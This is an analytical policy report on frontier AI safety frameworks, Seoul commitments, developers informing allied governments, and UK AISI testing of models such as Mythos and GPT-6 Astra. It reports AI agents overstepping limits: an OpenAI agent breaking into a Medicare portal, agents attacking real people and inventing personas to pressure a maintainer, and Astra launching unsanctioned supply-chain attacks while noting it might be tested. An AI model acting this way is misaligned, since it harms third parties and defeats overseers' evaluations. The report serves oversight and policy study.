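Larger US developers also have a better record on an earlier set of voluntary promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored sixteen companies on pledges they made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier developers, all scored at least 66%. The other ten scored 60% or less and averaged 40.7%. All six forum members have also published Seoul frameworks. The forum's technical guidance on carrying out such commitments may have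 helped, but its members are also the companies with the most staff and public attention.

### How assessors grade the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) is the most detailed examination of the documents themselves. Researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

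A low score against nuclear power's standards is not surprising in a field this young. It is more telling that a company adopting the best practice from the twelve frameworks on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where companies could borrow practices from other industries without waiting for new science. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described in detail a role like that of an executive risk officer.

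The Seoul text says that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. Yet every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because its thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. An allied government could not tell from such a framework, in advance, when the company would stop.

Stelling and colleagues scored the companies' documents, so their results do not show whether the companies followed them. They finished before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, so the 34% applies to the older version.

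The Future of Life Institute looks at conduct as well. Its researchers gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas, and five of the nine companies answered a survey. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The overall score averages the grades for the six areas on the US scale, where an A is 4.0, a C is 2.0 and the maximum is 4.3.

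| Company | Overall score | Safety framework grade | Status under the Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B− | Published, substantially implemented |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | Published, implementation in progress |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Published, implementation in progress |
| Meta | 1.32 | C− | Published, substantially implemented |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | Signed, not published |
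| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | Not signed |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | Published, implementation in progress |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | Not signed |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Signed, not published |

The last column is weaker evidence than it looks, because outsiders can't easily see whether a company has implemented its framework. In November 2025 the institute listed xAI's framework as substantially implemented, based on xAI's own survey answer. In 2026 xAI did not return the survey, and its status fell to "in progress". The framework grades are also not fully independent of the SaferAI study, since the index uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence.

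Still, two assessments using very different methods both ranked Anthropic first and found vague thresholds and weak independent oversight even among the leading companies. Companies got little credit for signing the commitments without publishing a framework. Z.ai, which signed, received the same D− for safety frameworks as Alibaba, which did not.

### Anthropic's change to its promise to stop

When Anthropic signed at Seoul, its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, contained a promise much like the one in paragraph IV. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that the policy defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

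Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix adds commitments that apply only when Anthropic is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

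The industry-wide recommendation and Anthropic's own plan differ most clearly for a model that could help expert teams create biological weapons far deadlier than past pandemics. Under the recommendation, a developer should make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause such a catastrophe. This would probably require security at about the fourth of the five levels defined by RAND, a US research organisation. Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers on the most worrying threats. If those measures fell short of the recommendation, Anthropic's policy would not require it to stop, but it would have to describe the gap in a published Risk Report and explain whether it believed the model's benefits justified the risks.

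Anthropic's main reason is its argument against pausing alone. In the policy, Anthropic adds that if one developer paused, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic (2026) also said in its announcement that thresholds were harder to use than it had expected. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer easily argue that the risk is low, but a longer laboratory trial did not clearly show that the risk is high. It also said that political interest in safety regulation had been weaker than it hoped, and that a company may be unable to achieve some safeguards alone. RAND describes its highest security level as "currently not possible" and says that reaching it will likely require help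 from national security agencies. Anthropic says it could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to comply with them, but that this would have undermined the purpose of the policy.

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute were not persuaded, and one wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute's index finds that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped similar pledges. It argues that standards can fall at every company if each one's restraint depends on its competitors, and it recommends that Anthropic restore the pause commitment.

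Whether the new policy is compatible with the Seoul commitments depends on how much the clause about evolving approaches allows. Anthropic did what that clause requires by announcing the change and giving its reasons. Earlier versions of its policy had also warned that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. But the clause only lets companies change how they achieve the outcomes, and the promise in paragraph IV contains no exception for what competitors do, so the critics have the better reading of the text. A company that exceeded its own threshold for intolerable risk and continued anyway because a rival had done so would break the promise, even if it explained its decision openly. The new policy weakens Anthropic's commitment to paragraph IV, but Anthropic has not said that it has continued past such a threshold, so it has not clearly breached the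 commitment.

Anthropic may be close to one of its policy's thresholds. In the February version, the threshold for automated AI research applies once a model could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. METR's November estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up uses a different baseline, so it cannot show whether Anthropic has reached the threshold. METR's *Published company policies* now lists version 3.4, the fourth revision since the February rewrite. For a foreign government, Anthropic's Risk Reports, the first of which METR faulted, therefore now matter more than its thresholds.

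### OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Astra model reached one of the company's own thresholds for severe risk. OpenAI restricted it in August 2026 and released it in September with a "critical" cyber rating. The release did not automatically break the Seoul promise, because paragraph IV allows a company to proceed if safeguards keep the residual risk below the threshold. Axios reported on 1 September that OpenAI would limit access to Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. On OpenAI's view, then, the critical rating describes what the model could do without those limits, and the relevant risk is that of the version people can use. The August restrictions are evidence that the framework affected the company's behaviour before release.

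Outsiders cannot easily check whether the limits are enough. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers identified the relevant weaknesses in June, before OpenAI rated Astra. OpenAI's framework lets its leaders override the internal Safety Advisory Group and leaves room to adjust requirements in response to competitors. OpenAI also told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify any external body about serious incidents or dangerous capabilities. The institute's index recommends that OpenAI make its thresholds measurable and commit to telling the authorities when a model crosses one.

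The commitments also let companies define which thresholds count as intolerable, whether by a model's capabilities, estimated risk, the safeguards in place or where people use the model. OpenAI can therefore treat a critical rating as a signal to add protection, while a critic can argue that the company should have stopped at that point. An allied government can learn more by asking what evidence showed that the safeguards held, who outside OpenAI saw it and whether anyone but the company's leaders could have blocked the release.

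### What happens when a signatory falls short

The Seoul text does not provide for an inspector, penalties or a procedure for removing a signatory. The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists only one update since publication, the addition of new signatories in February 2025. Nonprofits have done most of the public checking of whether companies have kept the commitments.

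Bad publicity is therefore the main consequence of breaking the promise, and it affects some companies more than others. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or their relations with regulators. More than a year after the Paris deadline, Mistral has not published a framework, and it has faced no consequences under the commitments.

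Legislators have turned some of the promises into legal duties. Anthropic says that the EU, California and New York have started to require frameworks from frontier developers, and that policies like its own helped shape those laws. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, with additional duties for models that pose systemic risks. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use internally. According to Stelling and colleagues, a developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A $1 million fine would be small for Anthropic, which has raised $65 billion in a single funding round, so the publicity and the legal finding may matter more.

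New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has also passed a law, SB 315. The Future of Life Institute treats it, together with the California and New York laws, as a baseline for judging companies.

California and New York go beyond the Seoul commitments on incident reporting. The Seoul signatories promised only to "work toward information sharing", without saying with whom. California requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. New York requires a report within 72 hours of when the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred. Both states shorten the limit to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

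However, the definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers theft of or tampering with model weights, and loss of control over a model, if they cause death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes, and a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models caused no reported injuries, so it would probably have to qualify under the deception category. Lawyers could dispute whether it does, because the attack began during a test.

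California also lets companies decide much of what their frameworks say. If a company removes a promise to pause from its framework, the state cannot fine it for breaking that promise. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, so a breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy is not necessarily a breach of the document the law covers.

The EU's law helps governments outside the United States more than the Seoul text does. It gives the AI Office, which is a foreign authority for most signatories, a legal basis for demanding information that the Seoul commitments reserve for home governments and trusted actors. Reports under the California and New York laws go to American authorities. None of these laws entitles the UK or Japan, which are outside the EU, to a warning from a US developer.

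## Informing allied governments about a new model or an incident

No law or commitment entitles most allied states to a warning, so a US developer largely decides what to tell them and when. In 2026 Anthropic had to decide whom to tell about a model that was unusually good at finding software flaws. OpenAI had to tell Australia that one of its AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) had broken into a government website. Between these two events, the US government showed that it could override a developer's choice.

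### What to tell, whom and when

The developer should begin with what it knows, because different kinds of information help different officials and carry different risks.

| Information | Use to an allied government | Main risk in sharing it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's dangerous capabilities | Agencies can prepare before release | Rivals learn what is now achievable |
| Ways around its safeguards | Testers can check whether a fix works | A leak gives criminals a method |
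| Security of the model weights | Intelligence agencies can judge the chance of theft | A thief learns where protection is weak |
| Flaws in the ally's own systems | The owner can repair them | Attackers may strike before the repair |
| Harm the model has already done | Authorities can investigate and warn people | The developer exposes itself to legal claims |

After an incident, a developer should first tell the state whose systems the model reached, whether or not it is an ally, because only that state can repair them. Deciding whom to tell first about a new model is harder, because the model could affect everyone. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the United States and its allies assess AI threats together, in a coalition of states that are "ready, willing, and able" to contribute. That standard favours countries with a capable AI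 safety institute and leaves out others that face the same attacks. To reach those countries too, a developer could send a general warning widely and share technical details only with governments that can protect them.

A warning about a new model must reach an ally early enough for it to act. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes a US executive order of 2 June that asked companies to submit models voluntarily for safety testing 30 days before release. An earlier draft reportedly set the period at 90 days until companies lobbied against it. Most allies have no comparable testing period.

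Thirty days would be far too long after an incident. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, which relays an Australian news report, quotes Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, as saying that the time between someone detecting a flaw and attackers using it had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours. Burke was arguing for new laws, so the figure needs some caution, but cyber agencies also say the interval is shrinking.

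The last choice is whether to tell the ally directly or go through the home government. A home government can advise on what the law allows and may have secure channels, but it can also delay or withhold a warning. In a separate study of AI crises, Chatham House advises companies to expand emergency channels with national officials before they need them. It also suggests that allied AI safety institutes form rapid-response teams. In an incident, the developer would do best to contact the affected state directly and inform its home government at the same time. The case for going through the home government is stronger for a briefing on sensitive capabilities, because a delay of a few days does less harm and the legal risk is greater.

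### Reasons to tell allies early

The most practical reason to inform allied governments is cyber defence. The *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026), published in June by the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's cyber intelligence agency, warns that assumptions about cyber risk can now become outdated within months. The Five Eyes are an intelligence-sharing group made up of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. Advance knowledge of a model can also lead directly to software fixes. ASD (2026) reported in April that Anthropic's Claude Mythos had identified 271 vulnerabilities that Mozilla fixed in a single release of its Firefox browser.

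However, a government may need a warning about a model without needing access to it. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reports that Australia's Department of Home Affairs told government bodies they "do not need access to the most advanced frontier AI models to stay protected" and wanted them to fix long-neglected security basics first. ASD gave this view some support in April, when it noted that Mythos often failed to make progress in networks divided into segments. Newer models may perform better in such networks, so the advice could soon be out of date.

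*Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier and Lie, 2026), an essay first published in Canada's *Globe and Mail*, argues that a democratic society should not let a for-profit company make such consequential choices or limit the society's own choices about its security. Briefing governments early only partly meets this objection, because the company still decides when to release the model, but it at least gives an elected government time to respond.

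An ally that depends on the US government for information also has to trust that government's motives. Anthropic's engineers reportedly help the US National Security Agency (NSA) use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries, according to Chatham House. A government that wants to exploit a software flaw has a reason to delay telling those who could repair it. If two governments receive the same evidence, each can notice when the other plays down or exaggerates a danger. Zelikow and colleagues want governments to be able to evaluate the most dangerous risks independently, although they mainly meant independence from companies.

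### Reasons to hold back

Every additional recipient makes a leak more likely. Just Security reports that at least one group gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors. Excluding foreign governments would not have prevented that leak, but the incident shows that outsiders can gain access to a restricted model even when its developer is trying hard to control it.

A briefing may also speed up the race. Ministers who learn of another country's powerful new capability may fund their own project, and a rival that hears about it knows what to aim for. How much this matters depends on how long the secret would have lasted. Just Security observes that Chinese companies have repeatedly matched US frontier models within months, partly through distillation. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted in June that many other companies would have models as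 capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. A few months is short, but it is about as long as the whole lead in Greenblatt's Plan C, so a developer following that plan has more to lose from a leak than most.

Choosing which allies to brief can also cause diplomatic harm. In June, G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for access to advanced AI. Chatham House expects such talk to increase fears of a cybersecurity gap between countries with access and those without. Export law can prevent a developer from giving an ally what it promised.

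Most of these objections are about access to a model or technical detail. They are much weaker against a short warning that a dangerous capability exists. They have almost no force when an ally's own systems are already exposed, because the ally then has the most to lose from a leak.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In early April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. Under an arrangement called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to roughly 50 organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* reports that Anthropic had briefed the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the Commerce Department and senior federal officials before the announcement. The NSA received access to the model.

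Allied governments mostly got access later than the first partners. The European Union negotiated for weeks before Anthropic offered it access in early June. SoftwareSeni's *Inside Project Glasswing and the Geopolitical Fight Over Mythos 5 Access*, a software company's blog post, dates access for the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to 11 days before the US directive of 12 June, which would be about two months after the first partners. The United Kingdom was involved earlier with the next model, Claude Fable 5. UK AISI helped test its safeguards in the weeks before its release. The UK's longer record probably helped. Zelikow and colleagues note that by late 2024 the British and American institutes were already testing unreleased models from three leading companies.

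| Date in 2026 | Change in access |
|---|---|
| Before the April announcement | Anthropic briefs US officials; the NSA gets access |
| Early April | About 50 organisations receive Mythos Preview |
| About 1 June | ENISA gets access |
| 2 June | Anthropic announces about 150 more organisations, in more than 15 countries |
| 12 June | A US directive bars foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic disables both for everyone |
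| 26 June | Anthropic says it may provide Mythos 5 to selected US companies and agencies |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the directive |
| 1 July | Fable 5 is available worldwide; Anthropic is working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to partners abroad |

Anthropic's announcement of 2 June does not name the 15 countries or any foreign government, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether a particular ally was included. It describes many of the new members as companies and nonprofits that maintain widely used software. Others came from industries such as power, water and healthcare. An allied government could therefore benefit from repaired software even if nobody had briefed it.

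This was a reasonable way to reduce harm quickly, because one fix to common software protects users in every country. It suited national agencies less well. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. An attack on an agency that serves one mid-sized country could not affect that many, however vital the agency is there.

Within two weeks of the announcement, Schneier and Lie objected that Anthropic alone was choosing. The *'Claude Mythos AI' directory*, an online reading list, includes an article by Mozur and Satariano whose headline refers to emergency responses from central banks and intelligence agencies around the world. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* reported in June that people in Europe had already feared the US government would use access to AI as leverage.

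The allies left out may have missed less than they feared. Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, showed that eight much smaller models could detect a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had presented as a frontier discovery. But the smaller models were looking for a flaw that Mythos had already found, which is easier than finding an unknown one, so the result does not show that they could have replaced Mythos.

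### The US directive of 12 June

Ten days after Anthropic promised further expansion overseas, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers US export controls, barred it from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models. The order applied even inside the United States because the deemed-export rule treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national as exporting it to that person's country. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government cited "national security authorities", but does not name a statute.

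The letter arrived at 5:21 pm in Washington. As Anthropic understood it, the suspected way around Fable 5's safeguards was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic replied that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same work and that defenders used them for it every day. It warned that applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

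Anthropic is the main source on the government's reasoning, and it had an obvious interest in making the problem sound small. The government's quick reversal gives Anthropic's account some support. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, withdrew the directive by letter on 30 June, 18 days after his department imposed it. Anthropic objected that the decision had not followed a clear legal process based on technical facts, but it did not dispute that a government should be able to block unsafe releases.

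Allied users lost access along with everyone else on 12 June, but US users got it back sooner. The first organisations to which Anthropic could restore Mythos 5, from 26 June, were all American. Cyber defenders in partner countries had to wait at least until the directive ended. Chatham House and SoftwareSeni both report that the EU lost its new access. Glasswing members abroad may have been able to keep using the older Mythos Preview, since Anthropic said the order did not affect its other models.

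The ban also applied to foreign staff at US companies. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, say that up to 70% of technical staff at leading US developers are foreign-born and conclude that the ban shut out most of their engineers. Their conclusion overstates the effect, because some foreign-born staff are US citizens. Even so, the ban could have prevented the employees who best understood a model from using it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advises companies to consider whether they need controls to establish their users' nationality.

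Several foreign suppliers used the ban to advertise. The Chinese company Z.ai released a freely downloadable model the next day and promoted it as available across borders. Japan's Sakana promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser treat these launches as responses to the ban, but Z.ai must have had its model almost ready beforehand, so the ban could have affected little more than the marketing. It is more plausible that the ban damaged trust. According to Axios, Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank told clients, "You can't rely on something that could be switched off".

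OpenAI was also affected. At about the same time, it limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners, reportedly at the government's request. A US developer that offers an ally continued access to a model should therefore state in writing that US law may interrupt that access, and agree with the ally on what it will receive if that happens. Information the ally already holds is more durable than access. As Anthropic described it, the order barred people from using the two models but did not forbid discussing them. An ally with a written list of flaws found in its systems could have kept fixing them throughout those 18 days.

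### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

In the Australian case, the harm had already happened and nobody outside OpenAI knew about it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, released to parliament on 23 November. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried to get non-public data from a government health institute and failed.

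The agent then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme, early on 19 June Australian time (18 June in the United States). It retrieved both public and non-public files. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's security team found the breach during a review of billions of agent runs. The team had recorded it internally by 12 August.

OpenAI notified Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at 2:42 am on 10 September. This is usually counted as 84 days after the breach, but it is 83 if both dates are in Australian time. OpenAI had known about the breach for at least 29 of those days. California's 15-day reporting limit would have expired on 27 August if it had applied.

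The email explained how the model had made the server carry out instructions without an account or password, and listed what the model had read and created. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model reached patient records, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. But OpenAI described the matter as a "security vulnerability" and sent the email to an inbox for members of the public to report flaws. Services Australia has a cyber operations centre that works around the clock, yet its staff first saw the email in a daily check about 35 hours later. That is more than three times the ten hours that, on Burke's figure, an attacker would need to use the flaw after finding it.

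Services Australia confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear until nine days after the email. The agency was responsible for that delay, but OpenAI could have avoided it by also contacting people it already knew. The Department of Finance's *Ministerial Meeting Brief* shows that OpenAI had requested a meeting between its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, and Gallagher in September 2025. That December, an OpenAI employee sent government officials a draft press release for a joint event, according to emails released by Australia's industry department, DISR (2026). Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email arrived. Altman may not have known about the breach, but his company had recorded it some three weeks earlier.

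Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in late September, after his staff worried that OpenAI would announce it first. Kwon appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October and apologised, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reported. Altman had declined to attend.

Kwon gave two reasons for how OpenAI handled the matter. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes him as saying that the company wanted more facts before contacting those affected. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports his second reason, that staff saw it as a technical matter and looked for technical counterparts. Wanting more facts is understandable, but Services Australia could not fix the vulnerability while OpenAI was investigating.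 Kwon conceded that it was "better to inform even with partial information". He also agreed that the agency might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

OpenAI told the inquiry that it now notifies affected parties immediately and monitors models in real time during tests. The week before, it had reported another breach to the state of New South Wales within 48 hours. By then it had confirmed that its agents had accessed data in at least five Australian government websites, and it had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents. The company was spending more than US$500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of old records. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had checked hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar Australian case.

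On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid government review. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, a Reuters report, describes plans for a 2027 bill and an AI safety regulator that could fine companies and evaluate models. Albanese told reporters that the recommendations included mandatory reporting. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes more cautious wording, that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The government published the recommendations but not the review's findings.

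Australia is considering six duties for AI companies, according to UA.News' *Австралія розгляне обов’язкове повідомлення про інциденти з ШІ*, which relays a report by *The Guardian*. They include telling the government promptly about incidents and allowing independent assessment of models. The government has not yet set a reporting deadline, but companies that report in time are expected to get some protection from penalties. This protection makes sense when the developer may be the only one who knows about an incident, since a company that expects to be fined for reporting has a reason to keep quiet.

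OpenAI is unlikely to be punished. HeadTopics reports that the agent broke no current law, and that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. That explanation is not a finding that the breach was legal. OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome a legal duty to report, and acknowledged that reporting was still voluntary.

### How an outsider can judge whether notice was adequate

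The dates are the easiest thing to check. An outsider needs to know when the developer learned of the problem and when a responsible official received the warning. A company that publishes only the second date may be hiding weeks of delay. Also publishing the date of the event shows how long the company's monitoring took to detect it, which was nearly eight weeks in the Medicare case. For a new model, it is useful to compare the date an ally heard about it with the release date and with the date the home government heard.

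It also matters who received the notice. A message to a general inbox is weak evidence that a government was informed until someone replies. Good evidence would be confirmation of receipt from a named official or a staffed operations centre, and a second contact senior enough to alert other agencies. A company that has access to ministers can find such a contact.

The notice should allow the recipient to act without waiting for a meeting. After an incident, the developer should name the affected system, state what the model read or changed and when, attach logs, and list what remains unknown. Later corrections are a good sign, because an early notice will usually contain mistakes. A notice about a new model should include test results, known weaknesses in the safeguards, and whether the developer expects to release the model despite those weaknesses.

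Totals such as "more than 15 countries" and "more than 100 organisations" should be broken down, because they don't show whether a particular ally was told, or told in time. A developer could publish the list of countries and the date each was told without revealing any technical detail. If secrecy prevents that, outsiders should look for confirmation from the ally, since only the ally can say whether the warning arrived in time to be useful.

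## Letting foreign institutes test models and answering foreign regulators

A government can form its own view of a model's risks if its specialists test the model, though it still depends on the developer for access. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI* describes UK AISI as one of the few independent bodies with direct access to some of the most powerful models before release. AISI cannot approve or ban a model, but the European Union has that kind of power over models sold in its market. South Korea has also passed a law that applies to US developers.

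### The terms of a test

AISI has no legal power to demand access to a closed model, so it relies on agreements with developers. It lists voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI, and a research memorandum with Google DeepMind. AISI needs no agreement to test open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. In July 2026, AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, published a joint test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that the model trailed the leading closed US models on cyber tasks.

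The developer of a closed model chooses which version to give an institute for testing. It often supplies an unreleased version, so a result may not hold for the product customers later use. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told The Indian Express in August that the public could not get the versions AISI had just tested.

Testers turn a model's safeguards off or leave them on depending on what they want to learn. They need the safeguards off to find out what the model could do for someone who had defeated them. OpenAI says that in a July test of GPT-5.6 Sol, AISI disabled the model's cyber classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests. To find out whether the safeguards work, testers leave them on and attack them. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports 1.8 million such attempts against 22 models, which exposed weaknesses in every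 model and produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, or about one for every 29 attempts.

Outside evaluators often have little time to test a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) doesn't give the length of AISI's test of Astra, but it reports that Apollo Research, another evaluator, had three days. For two of those days, Apollo could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Astra often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

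AISI shares its findings with the developer, which can then strengthen its safeguards before release. The public may see much less. The 22 models in Raconteur's figures were anonymous, and at the time AISI had published only two detailed evaluations of named models. A customer or a third government could not tell from the anonymous results which model to avoid.

### The test of Claude Mythos Preview

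Around the time Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, AISI tested how well the model could attack computer networks when told to. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of task. In the first, the model had to break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

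The second was a simulated attack on a company's network in 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview could not finish another simulation, which involved industrial control systems.

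No defenders monitored the simulated networks, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but that the tests did not show whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

AISI does not mention any change Anthropic made because of the test, and there may have been little to change. Anthropic had already decided to limit the model to selected partners, and a capability test measures a danger but doesn't identify a fault the developer can fix. The results were more useful to people who run networks. AISI advised them to install security updates promptly and restrict access.

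The results also went out of date quickly. In May AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). A government relying on the April figures would have underestimated the model within weeks. An agreement that covers only one test before release is therefore weak, and an institute should ask to test later versions too.

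A state tester can also credibly compare rival companies' models, which no developer can do. On its hardest tasks, AISI measured a 71.4% success rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos, Digital Today reports. Running similar tests for years also shows the trend. In November 2025, AISI estimated that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened this estimate to 4.7 months, and both models then exceeded the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

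### The test of GPT-6 Astra

AISI had a recent reason to test whether Astra would attack targets that nobody had told it to attack. In July it had run seven models through simulated networks 122 times, with live internet access so that they could download tools. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* reports that agents acted against real people and organisations in ten of those runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, two by GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented people online to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

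AISI built a test for Astra in which none of this could happen for real, because other AI models simulated the internet and every tool Astra used. AISI gave Astra a difficult cybersecurity challenge, with records showing that earlier attempts had failed and internet access that appeared to have been left on by accident. It then watched for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker inserts malicious code into software that others rely on.

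When the instructions did not specify whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When they ruled it out more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500 runs. Any company that uses such agents can easily write clearer instructions, but two attacks in 500 runs would still be too many for a company that runs millions of agents. Astra often asked for permission first, but in 27% of cases it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In a separate test, AISI found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research.

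Astra's chain of thought often mentioned that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified errors in it, which is the main reason to doubt these numbers. If Astra attacks only targets it has identified as fake, the results are much less alarming. However, in earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly labelled parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their instructions. AISI was still running experiments on this when OpenAI released Astra.

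OpenAI's account of the test does not mention any changes in response to it. The company extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to customers' use of Astra, but it attributes this to its experience using the model internally. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether AISI's findings affected the release.

The case does show why a tester should be free to publish. OpenAI included AISI's results for Astra in the system card on release day, but gave no figure from the same test for GPT-5.6 Sol. The card's summary called Astra better aligned than Sol, and OpenAI's own tests support that. On 28 September AISI reported in its own post that Astra carries out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's previous models. The Next Web put the rates at 29.2% for Astra and 6.3% for Sol. The system card gave a much lower rate for Astra, 12%, perhaps because the two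 figures cover different conditions or are based on different ways of counting attacks. OpenAI's and AISI's claims could both be true of the situations each tested, but people who read only the system card would not have learned that Astra did worse than Sol on this kind of task.

### The network of institutes

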